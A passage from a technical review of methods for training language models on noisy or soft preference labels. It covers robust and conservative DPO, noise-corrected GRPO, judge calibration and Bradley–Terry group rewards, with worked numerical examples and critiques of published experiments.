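| Mistral 7B, summaries | 49.6 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 |

Robust DPO beat plain DPO in all six cases at this noise level, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, it did better in three cases and worse in three, and with no added flips it did worse in all six. That pattern fits the theory if the original labels contained few random errors, since debiasing then adds variance and removes little bias. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO with Mistral and better with Llama.

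ROPO's lead on summaries is probably too large to be due to noise tolerance alone. Without added label flips, Mistral trained with ROPO won 79.0 per cent of comparisons, against 63.0 per cent with DPO. *ROPO* attributes such gains to errors already in the dataset. But the pairs ROPO adds also teach the policy to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, and the summary test compares the policy's summaries with those same responses.

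An experiment with Mistral on UltraFeedback shows the loss's contribution more clearly by adding ROPO's components one at a time. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3, filtering then raised it to 88.1, and the resampled pairs lowered it to 87.7. *ROPO* calls filtering the most effective part, although the loss produced the largest gain at both 20 and 40 per cent flips. With no added flips, the loss alone reduced the win rate from 90.6 to 89.2.

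### Why uniform smoothing has no effect in GRPO

In GRPO with 0/1 rewards, label smoothing corresponds to replacing each reward R with ε + (1 − 2ε)R. This shifts every reward by ε and multiplies the gaps between them by 1 − 2ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the gaps, so dividing by it removes the rescaling.

In a group where one response out of four is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, which gives advantages of 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for the others. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 changes the rewards to 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean to 0.35 and the standard deviation to 0.26, but the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. Debiased rewards of 1.33 and −0.33 give the same advantages. The only difference comes from the small constant in the divisor, and it is negligible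 for a group with mixed outcomes.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so smoothing multiplies all the advantages by 1 − 2ε. Lowering the learning rate and strengthening the KL penalty could achieve the same thing. So in both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, uniform smoothing doesn't change how the responses in a group compare with one another. It also can't provide a finite target as it does in DPO, because a policy gradient has no target margin.

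### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse judges that mark answers right or wrong and may err more often in one direction. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer receives a reward of 1, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the chance that a correct answer receives 0. If r is the true reward, the recorded reward averages

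ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r.

In Dr. GRPO, noise therefore multiplies the average gradient by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which becomes 1 − 2ε when the two rates are equal. In GRPO, noise also changes the standard deviation of the rewards. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and large groups, GRPO multiplies true differences in reward by 1.4 for a prompt the policy gets right 50% of the time and by 1.7 for one it gets right 95% of the time. With clean rewards, the multipliers are 2 and 4.6. Noise thus weakens the signal on every prompt and removes most of the extra weight GRPO gives to easy ones.

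El Mansouri and colleagues correct each reward in the same way as robust DPO corrects a label:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

They tested this with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, by flipping rewards at known rates. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, without and with the correction. When trained with clean rewards, Qwen3 0.6B solved 74.3 per cent and Llama 3.2 1B solved 65.7 per cent.

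| ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ | Advantages multiplied by | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 2 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 3.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 10 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

They then used real reward models and converted the models' scores to 0 or 1. On GSM8K the largest gain was 6.7 points, from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent for the Llama model. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems Qwen gained 1.5 points and Llama gained 0.1. The reward model for code accepted 53 per cent of wrong programs.

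These gains may not come from removing noise. Every prompt has the same two error rates, so after centring, the correction multiplies all Dr. GRPO advantages by one constant, which is 1.7 for the run with the 6.7-point gain. Training would be the same with uncorrected rewards, a learning rate 1.7 times as high and a KL penalty 0.59 times as strong. The weaker penalty could help, because El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, noisy rewards make GRPO settle at a lower success rate. But a developer could get this benefit by tuning the penalty, without estimating error rates.

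Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The main runs had no limit on how far an update could change a response's probability. In shorter runs with Llama, the correction added 5.6 to 6.7 points without a limit, but with a very tight limit its effect ranged from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 1.2. Multiplying the advantages helps less if a limit stops the policy from moving further.

For GRPO itself, El Mansouri and colleagues recognise that the division would cancel the correction, so they divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. They calculate it by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the flips should have added. The estimate is unreliable in small groups. With the error rates of one of their reward models (0.216 and 0.324) and their five responses per prompt, a group with four responses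 marked correct has an estimated variance of −0.15. They replace negative values with a small positive floor, which then determines the size of the advantages.

This version raised the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B from 76.5 to 79.1 per cent with one reward model and from 72.4 to 75.2 per cent with the other. Correcting the rewards but keeping the ordinary division gave 72.8 and 73.1 per cent. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop from 76.5 to 72.8 as evidence that the correction needs both parts. But by their own argument, correcting only the rewards changes nothing, so the drop of 3.7 points must come almost entirely from chance differences between runs. The gains from the full correction are smaller than that, and each result comes from a single seed.

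### Backward and forward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the programs and language models that check mathematical answers. A program that requires an exact match may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3, while a language model may accept a wrong solution because it opens with a reassuring phrase.

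The backward correction uses the same corrected reward as noise-corrected GRPO. The forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and gives each response one of two fixed weights, ρ⁻ if the checker accepts it and ρ⁻ − 1 if the checker rejects it. With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ of 0.1 and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ of 0.2, an accepted response has a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. A truly correct response is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A truly wrong one averages −0.7, which is −(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). Training therefore works by making wrong responses less likely, and the average update points in the same direction as with clean rewards.

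The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. Its weight is the recorded reward minus a constant baseline, 1 − ρ⁻, so the rate doesn't change the average gradient, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, the baseline does affect the variance and the point at which GRPO's limits on update size take effect.

Both corrections avoid the cancellation by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. By default, the forward correction doesn't subtract the group mean either. If a checker rejects all the responses to a prompt, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction lowers the probability of every response. The corrected runs therefore differ from ordinary GRPO in more than their treatment of noise.

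When rewards were artificially flipped at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, both corrections performed nearly as well as training on clean rewards. In a harder test, the errors depended on the format of the answer. The false-negative rate was 0.05 for ordinary formats and 0.45 for unusual ones, and the same answer to the same problem always received the same verdict. Across six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved an average of 20.3 per cent before training, 17.6 per cent after training on uncorrected rewards, 31.2 per cent with the backward correction and 31.9 per cent with the forward one.

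Neither correction uses the format, so neither can remove an error that depends on it. The gain of about 14 points must come from something else, and the different treatment of the group mean and standard deviation is an obvious candidate. A run on uncorrected rewards without dividing by the standard deviation would have shown how much this contributed.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with a rule-based checker's real errors. A small language model, TinyV, rechecked some of the answers the checker had rejected. The table compares the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over the same six sets.

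| Model | Rule-based checker | TinyV alone | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain checker, averaged over five seeds. Accepting the answers that TinyV restored, without the correction, did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models. TinyV's own mistakes may explain this, because wrongly overturning a rejection rewards an incorrect answer.

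### Estimating the error rate

Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their proofs but choose it by trial in practice. On the dialogue data, they trained with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept the value whose policy agreed best with held-out labels. Those labels also contain errors, but symmetric flips change a true accuracy of a to ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so the most accurate policy still scores highest on average. The chosen value works well in the loss but need not equal the judge's flip probability.

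El Mansouri and colleagues measure the false-positive and false-negative rates directly. They set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, about 1,500 for GSM8K, and change numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. They then calculate both rates from the reward model's verdicts on the altered and unaltered solutions. Their theory guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the resulting value of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is within about a fifth to a quarter of the true value. But altered numbers may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, and this kind of correction fails if the judge's errors correlate with the policy's.

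Cai and colleagues use TinyV to recheck some of the responses that the checker rejects, which gives an estimate of the checker's false negative rate during training. Suppose the checker accepts 40 responses and rejects 60, and TinyV rechecks 12 of the rejected ones and finds two correct. Since 12 is a fifth of the rejections, this suggests ten false negatives among 50 correct responses, or a rate of 0.2. The calculation assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. The estimate is averaged over recent steps, so it can follow the policy as its answers change.

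Overestimating ε does more harm than underestimating it. For the pair with p = 0.9 and a true ε of 0.2, setting ε to 0.1 gives robust DPO a target win probability of 0.8. Setting it to 0.3 raises the average debiased label to 1.1, and the policy widens the margin without limit. Cai and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they deliberately supplied wrong rates. The backward correction still performed well when the rates were too low but deteriorated when they were too high, while the forward correction changed little in either case.

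Even a perfect estimate of the average error rate can be wrong for most pairs. Suppose the judge flips 5 per cent of verdicts on clear pairs and 35 per cent on near-ties, and the dataset contains equal numbers of both, so ε averages 0.2. For a clear pair with p = 0.98, the recorded win rate is 0.93 and robust DPO's average label is 1.22, so the margin grows without limit. For a near-tie with p = 0.55, the recorded rate is 0.515 and the average label is 0.525, which corrects only a small part of the error. Conservative DPO's average labels would be 0.76 for the clear pair and 0.51 for the near-tie.

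## Soft labels for individual pairs

With a single flip probability, every pair has the same assumed error rate, but judges probably make most of their errors on near-ties. A soft label q gives each pair its own win probability, and therefore its own target margin in the DPO loss, log[q/(1 − q)]. Whether this helps depends on how close q is to the true win probability and on which hard labels it replaces.

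### Where soft labels come from

A language model computes a probability for each possible verdict before it gives one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed a judge two responses numbered 1 and 2 and read off the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". If these are −0.3 and −1.8, the gap is 1.5 and the soft label is σ(1.5), or 0.82. Estimating this number by averaging ten sampled verdicts would still leave a standard error of 0.12.

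Lee and colleagues found position bias, especially in smaller judges, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. This works well when the bias is small, like the bonus of 0.5 in the sky example. It works less well when the bias is large. If an unbiased judge would prefer A to B with probability 0.75, a judge that adds 3 to the score of the first response prefers A with probability 0.98 in one order and 0.13 in the other, and the average is only 0.56. Averaging the log-odds (4.1 and −1.9) would cancel the bonus exactly and restore 0.75.

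People can supply soft labels by voting as a panel or by giving graded answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* notes that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the response, which turns the phrase into a label of 0.75.

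A reward model provides a soft label through the Bradley–Terry formula, σ((r₁ − r₂)/T). The temperature T controls how far a given score gap moves the label from one half.

Lee and colleagues used the judge's soft labels to train a reward model, and then trained a policy on its scores. Human evaluators preferred the policy's summaries to those of the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. The experiment changed both the judge and the form of the label, so it is evidence that a language model can replace human annotators, but it does not show whether soft labels work better than hard ones.

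The same idea works for scoring a single response. In a second method, Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and used that average directly as the reward. Human evaluators preferred this method's summaries 60 per cent of the time when comparing them with summaries from the reward-model method, which used a judge of the same size.

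### When a soft label beats a hard one

Suppose the true win probability of a pair is p, and the judge picks the first response with probability p + b, where b is the judge's bias on that pair. The average of m independent verdicts has an expected squared error of

b² + (p + b)(1 − p − b)/m.

More verdicts reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged. Only the first term remains with a soft label taken from the judge's probability, if that probability matches how often the judge would pick the response.

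At p = 0.7, one verdict from an unbiased judge has an expected squared error of 0.21. A soft label does better on that pair unless it is off by more than √0.21, or about 0.46. This standard is so lenient that even a label of 0.3, which favours the wrong response, meets it with a squared error of 0.16.

Training combines thousands of pairs, which makes the standard much stricter. If n similar pairs affect the same parameters, the variance of their average hard label is 0.21/n. Errors in soft labels also average out if they differ at random from pair to pair, but an error shared across pairs does not.

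| Shared error of the soft labels | Pairs beyond which unbiased hard labels are more accurate |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 84 |
| 0.01 | 2,100 |

A judge that adds 0.05 to every bulleted answer is therefore worse than one unbiased human verdict per pair once the dataset contains about a hundred such pairs. This assumes that the hard labels come from a better source. If they come from the same judge, they have the soft labels' bias in addition to their own variance.

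How a developer turns the judge's probability into a hard label also matters a lot. The developer can sample a verdict, or apply a threshold and record a 1 whenever the probability exceeds one half. The table compares the options for a pair with p = 0.7 and a judge whose probability is exactly right.

| Label | Average label | Variance | Squared error | Average signal at zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
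| Soft label | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sampled verdict | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Thresholded verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Soft labels remove the verdict variance that comes from sampling verdicts. Thresholded verdicts don't have this variance, but they exaggerate every preference in favour of the response the judge rates higher. Comparing soft labels with sampled verdicts therefore tests something different from comparing them with thresholded verdicts, which explains much of the disagreement between published results.

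### Can developers trust a judge's probabilities?

A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first response in 80 per cent of the pairs it labels q = 0.8, and likewise for every other value of q. Its average confidence (the larger of q and 1 − q) should then equal the rate at which its preferred response matches a person's choice, which is easy to check.

The evidence suggests that judges are often overconfident by this measure. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, to label three common datasets of summaries and dialogues, and found the labels concentrated between 0.95 and 1. On 861 pairs of plans for everyday tasks, the same judge agreed with people 81.3 per cent of the time. These measurements come from different pairs, so they don't prove that the judge was overconfident on either set. But human agreement on MT-Bench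 implies an average majority of between 81 and 89 per cent, and pairs that split people 95 to 5 would have to be much clearer than those.

Reward models trained on hard labels can be far more overconfident. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* trained small reward models on 32,768 pairs and measured their loss against the probabilities of a much larger reward model, treated as the truth. Predicting 0.5 for every pair gives a loss of 0.69. Gemma 2 2B, trained only on pairs with a winner, had a loss of 6.48. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties reduced this to 0.60, while accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose only from 83.2 to 84.9 per cent. So a reward model can rank responses well and still produce poor soft labels.

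Developers can reduce a judge's general overconfidence by fitting a temperature T to a small set of human votes. With T = 2, a label of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The temperature moves every label towards one half by the same rule, so it can't correct a label that favours the wrong response.

Lee and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning before they read off the token probabilities. This consistently improved its agreement with people, but it makes the probabilities harder to interpret because they now depend on the reasoning text. Suppose the reasoning favours A in 70 per cent of samples, and the judge then gives A a probability of 0.98. In the other 30 per cent, the reasoning favours B and A gets 0.02. The average over many reasoning texts is 0.69, but a label based on one text is either 0.98 or 0.02. The variance of that label is 0.19, almost as high as the 0.21 of a sampled hard label.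 To get a useful soft label, the developer has to average over several reasoning texts.

Reasoning is probably not the only cause of extreme labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used labelling prompts from Lee and colleagues. The prompts for summaries and helpfulness called for a rationale, while the one for harmlessness called for an immediate choice, yet labels near 1 dominated in all three datasets.

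The way a developer trains a reasoning judge also matters. If training rewards the judge for matching the recorded verdict, the expected reward on a pair with p = 0.7 is highest when the judge always picks the first response, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization instead trains a reasoning judge on the likelihood of the recorded preferences. Write q(z) for the probability that the recorded verdict receives after the reasoning text z. The likelihood of the verdict is the average of q(z) over reasoning texts, and the gradient of its logarithm is

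E[ (q(z)/E[q(z)]) · (∇ log π(z) + ∇ log q(z)) ].

Training therefore reinforces reasoning texts in proportion to the probability they give the recorded verdict. On average over many verdicts, the likelihood is highest when the judge's averaged probability equals the recorded win rate, here 0.7. The average has to come before the logarithm, because averaging log q(z) would penalise a judge whose reasoning texts disagree, even if their average probability was exactly right.

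### Graded feedback

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* reports one of the clearest tests of verdict variance, because its hard labels were sampled. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true win probabilities for a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. The experimenters then drew labels from scales with two, three or five steps. Each label was one of the two steps on either side of the true probability, drawn at random so that its expected value equaled that probability. For p = 0.7 on the three-step scale, the label is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4.

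The variance of such a label is the distance from p to the step below multiplied by the distance from p to the step above. The table gives this variance for p = 0.7 and the RewardBench accuracy (%), averaged over five runs, of two small reward models trained on the labels.

| Possible labels | Variance at p = 0.7 | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.21 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.06 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
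| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.02 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| The exact probability | 0 | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Allowing ties removes most of the variance and also produced most of the gain in accuracy. The differences were much smaller on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where Llama's accuracy rose only from 93.3 per cent with hard labels to 93.8 per cent with exact ones. The benefit was therefore mainly on unfamiliar material.

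The accompanying theory requires the labels for a pair to average to the share of people who prefer the first response. The simulated labels meet this condition by construction, but real annotators' labels may not. If 90 per cent of readers would prefer the first response but every annotator calls it "slightly better", each label is 0.75, and asking more annotators doesn't correct the error of 0.15.

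### Inferring which labels are reliable

Most datasets have one hard label per pair and no probabilities. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, a method also known as RE-PO, construct soft labels from the policy's own estimates. Let s be the policy's probability that the recorded winner is better, and η the annotator's reliability, the chance that a label from this person is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

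w = sη / [sη + (1 − s)(1 − η)].

For each batch, the method computes w for every pair, then trains the policy with w as the soft label and moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of that person's labels. At the start of training s is 0.5, so w equals η and the method is the same as uniform smoothing with ε = 1 − η. As the policy learns, w begins to vary between pairs. With η = 0.8, w is 0.97 for a label that the policy strongly supports (s = 0.9) and 0.31 for one that it strongly contradicts (s = 0.1).

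In Cao and colleagues' formula, the push towards the recorded winner is w − s. This is positive whenever η is above one half, because a verdict from an annotator that reliable always raises the probability that its winner is better. A suspect label therefore loses most of its influence but never reverses the update, although Cao and colleagues say it does once w falls towards 0. In the example with s = 0.1, the push is 0.21, compared with 0.9 in ordinary DPO. The gradient is the same as that of the exact loss for known flip rates, which Chowdhury and colleagues derived and set aside, except that this method also estimates the rate.

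The estimate depends on the policy being calibrated. Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the true reliability if the policy's probabilities match the true preferences and are not all one half. But the policy learns these probabilities from the same labels. If it overfits and reaches an s near 1 on every pair, every w is also near 1, and so is η, which would mean that the annotator almost never makes mistakes.

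Cao and colleagues added the method to DPO and three related losses, then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report gains of up to 7.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. For Arena-Hard, they report a maximum gain of 7.0 per cent in the abstract but 5.4 per cent in the introduction.

DPO-PRO starts from soft labels and, to guard against errors in them, trains on the label that gives the highest loss within a range around each one. In the simplest case, the range covers everything within δ of the soft label q. Because the DPO loss is linear in the label with slope −m, the worst case adds δ|m| to the loss, which penalises wide margins. With δ = 0.1, a label of 0.8 has the same target margin as a label of 0.7 without the penalty, and any label between 0.4 and 0.6 has a target margin of zero. This protects the policy against overconfident labels on near-ties, but it also discards small preferences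 that are real.

### Distilling a reward model

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy so that its margin m matches the gap Δ between a reward model's scores for the two responses. They use the loss (Δ − m)², without converting the gap to a probability.

A soft label of σ(Δ) in the DPO loss has the same target margin as the squared loss but weights pairs differently. At zero margin, the squared loss has a coefficient of −2Δ, while the soft-label coefficient can't exceed one half in magnitude. A pair with a gap of 6 therefore gets 30 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.2 under the squared loss, but only 10 times under the soft-label loss. This makes the squared loss relatively insensitive to noise on near-ties but more sensitive to errors in large gaps. Large gaps are hard to estimate from preference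 data because the first response nearly always wins whether the gap is 5 or 6.

Fisch and colleagues want a finite target for the reward gap because of a problem with DPO when each pair has one hard label. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a policy that can set each response's probability freely. The DPO loss is then lowest when every losing response has zero probability. The winning responses only need some probability above zero, so nearly all the probability can move to text that appears nowhere in the dataset. Raising β slows the approach to this solution but doesn't change it, whereas a finite reward gap rules it out.

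A reward model pools evidence across pairs, so the distilled target for a pair also depends less on the judge's verdict on that pair. This reduces the effect of randomly flipped verdicts, as long as the reward model hasn't memorised them.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on data with a misleading link between length and quality, but no random label flips. They used an oracle reward model to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, then selected 30,000 pairs so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of cases. They report that distillation performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, particularly in its pessimistic form, which adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. One version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length preferences, so that they would not all share the same bias.

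### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that soft labels can make a policy worse if they enter the ordinary DPO loss. It calls that combination conservative DPO, although each pair has its own label instead of a uniform ε. Its alternative, geometric DPO, replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, using q and 1 − q as the weights. With the favoured response listed first, the loss simplifies to

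−log σ((2q − 1)m).

The factor 2q − 1 is 0 for a tie and 1 for a certain preference. The push towards the favoured response is (2q − 1)[1 − σ((2q − 1)m)]. The table compares this push with those in DPO with thresholded labels and conservative DPO. A negative value means training narrows the margin.

| Soft label q | Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
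| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 |

The two soft-label methods are identical at zero margin and differ more as the margin grows. Conservative DPO stops widening a pair's margin once it matches the pair's label. Geometric DPO has no finite target, so it keeps widening every margin, including those of near-ties. By a margin of 3, it pushes a near-tie almost as hard as DPO does, so it delays the overreaction to near-ties but doesn't prevent it.

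The paper tested the methods by training PaLM 2-XS to write plans for everyday tasks, on about 60,000 pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L then judged the trained policy's plans against its own. The table gives the policy's win rates in per cent after the experimenters flipped a share of the labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
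| 10% | 83.0 | 73.4 | 84.3 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 71.7 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 70.6 | 81.1 |

Label noise explains little of the gap between conservative DPO and the other two methods, because most of the gap exists without any flipped labels. Geometric DPO also doesn't tolerate flips better than DPO. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, it lost 4.4 points and DPO lost 3.6. Geometric DPO still led DPO by 1.3 to 1.5 points with flipped labels, but this was measured on 861 test prompts with one training run per setting, so chance could explain much of the lead.

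Conservative DPO's low scores are better explained by its finite target. The hard labels in this experiment were thresholded, so there was no verdict variance for soft labels to remove. Soft labels instead made the policy stop earlier, because many of them lay between 0.7 and 0.9, which correspond to target margins of only 0.8 to 2.2. The evaluation counted wins without penalising distance from the reference policy, so it favoured methods that moved further from it.

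Two further results support this account. In the original pairs from the three common datasets, most labels were above 0.95, which put their target margins above 2.9. With these pairs, conservative DPO beat DPO on two of the datasets (65.8 to 63.0 per cent on summaries and 77.8 to 76.1 on harmlessness) and lost by 1.4 points on the third. On a version of the planning data without the labels of 0.8 and above, conservative DPO fell further behind, scoring 68.6 per cent to DPO's 84.8.

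*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes the problem to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. Conservative DPO classified preferences most accurately of the three on average. DPO was right on 94.0 per cent of pairs like those in training but only 61.6 per cent of pairs that included a plan by GPT-4. At test time, however, the policy always chose its most likely next token, so a shift in probabilities affected the output only if it changed which token was most likely. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO recovered the preferences accurately, but its most likely action stayed in a low-reward region where the training data had a peak.

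A smaller β might have solved the same problem. Conservative DPO stops once it has moved the log-ratio between policy and reference by log[q/(1 − q)]/β, so halving β doubles that shift. The main experiments on planning used β = 0.1 for DPO and conservative DPO and 0.3 for geometric DPO. The paper compares several values of β for DPO and geometric DPO, but a similar search for conservative DPO would show whether soft labels need a new loss.

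Part of the noise test shows how much β matters. In some runs, the experimenters averaged the soft labels over possible flips instead of flipping them. If they used the paper's formula for known noise, the averaging multiplied 2q − 1 by 1 − 2ε, which in geometric DPO has the same effect as lowering β from 0.3 to 0.24, 0.18 or 0.12, depending on the noise level. The win rates fell to 84.6, 83.0 and 81.8 per cent, nearly as low as with real flips.

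The judge may also have favoured longer plans. In the two sample tasks that the paper prints for these methods, the plans from conservative DPO had three and six steps, those from DPO six and eight, and those from geometric DPO seven and eleven, the same order as the win rates. Two examples are weak evidence, but a judge told to look for complete and informative plans could easily favour longer ones. Because PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and scored the results, such a bias would help the policies that learned it best.

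Geometric DPO did have an advantage when the policy generated new pairs during training and supplied its own preference estimates as labels. Turning these estimates into hard labels made DPO worse. Two responses from the same policy are often close in quality, and a hard label treats a weak estimate of 0.52 as a certain preference. In geometric DPO, the factor 2q − 1 reduces the initial gradient from such a pair to 1/25 of its size under DPO.

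### A synthetic comparison

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) compared hard and soft labels under three levels each of four kinds of corruption: Gaussian noise with outliers, a shift between training and test data, flipped labels and heavy-tailed noise. The study is small and has a single author. Its policies were networks of 8,000 to 260,000 parameters that chose among four artificial items, and it used no language model.

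Wang reports that hard labels did better in seven of the 12 scenarios and soft labels in five, and concludes that hard labels suit extreme random noise. But in the study's full results table, hard labels did better in ten of the 12 scenarios without a reference policy, and soft labels did better in nine of the 12 with one. The second comparison is closer to DPO, whose margins are always relative to a reference policy. Most differences in that comparison were below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Wang reports a spread between runs of up to 0.05 for most entries.

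In the six scenarios with Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise, the soft labels also didn't serve their purpose, because Wang computed them with the Bradley–Terry formula from item scores that were already corrupted. If two items are nearly equal and an outlier adds 5 to the score of the worse one, the label favours that item at 0.99, which is almost the same as a wrong hard label. The metric used to compare methods, the probability that the policy gives to the best item, also rewards confident policies. A policy that correctly gives two nearly equal items almost the same probability scores about 0.5, while one that exaggerates the difference can score close to 1.

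## Bradley–Terry win probabilities as rewards within a group

A soft label describes one pair, but GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group. A developer can obtain these rewards by having a judge compare the responses, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and using the fitted win probabilities. The fit combines evidence from all the comparisons, so the other verdicts can partly correct a mistaken one. The improvement over counting wins depends on which pairs the judge compared, and is close to zero if it compared every pair equally often.

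### From verdicts to advantages

The procedure has five steps.

1. The policy writes G responses to a prompt.
2. The judge compares some or all of the G(G − 1)/2 pairs, perhaps more than once.
3. The developer finds the scores s that maximise Σ w_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) − (λ/2) Σ s_i², where w_ij is the number of times response i beat response j.
4. The fitted scores give a win probability σ(s_i − s_j) for every pair, including pairs that the judge never compared. The reward R_i is the average of response i's win probabilities against the other G − 1 responses.
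5. GRPO or Dr. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages.

The first term in step 3 is the log-likelihood of the verdicts, and the second is a penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, an undefeated response would get an infinite score, because raising its score always makes its wins more likely. The same happens whenever the responses split into two sets and one set won every comparison between them. This is common in small groups with few comparisons.

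The strength of the penalty, λ, can matter as much as the data. Suppose the judge compares two responses once. The winner's fitted win probability is 0.66 with λ = 1 and 0.89 with λ = 0.1. Ten wins out of ten with λ = 1 also give 0.89, so reducing the penalty tenfold has the same effect as counting the single verdict ten times.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares three responses. A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and C beats A in their only comparison. The unpenalised fit gives scores of about 0.34 for A, 0 for B and −0.34 for C. The fitted probability that A beats C is then σ(0.68), or 0.66, although the only hard label for that pair is 0 because A lost.

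The fit also uses the other eight comparisons. On their own, these would put A 1.1 above B and B 1.1 above C, giving A a win probability of 0.90 over C. A's single loss to C lowers this to 0.66. A penalty with λ = 1 would lower it further, to 0.60.

A's average win probability is 0.62, B's is 0.50 and C's is 0.38. Three simpler ways of summarising the same verdicts give different rewards.

| Reward | A | B | C |
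|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted win probability, averaged over opponents | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Wins divided by comparisons | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Win rate against each opponent, averaged over opponents | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
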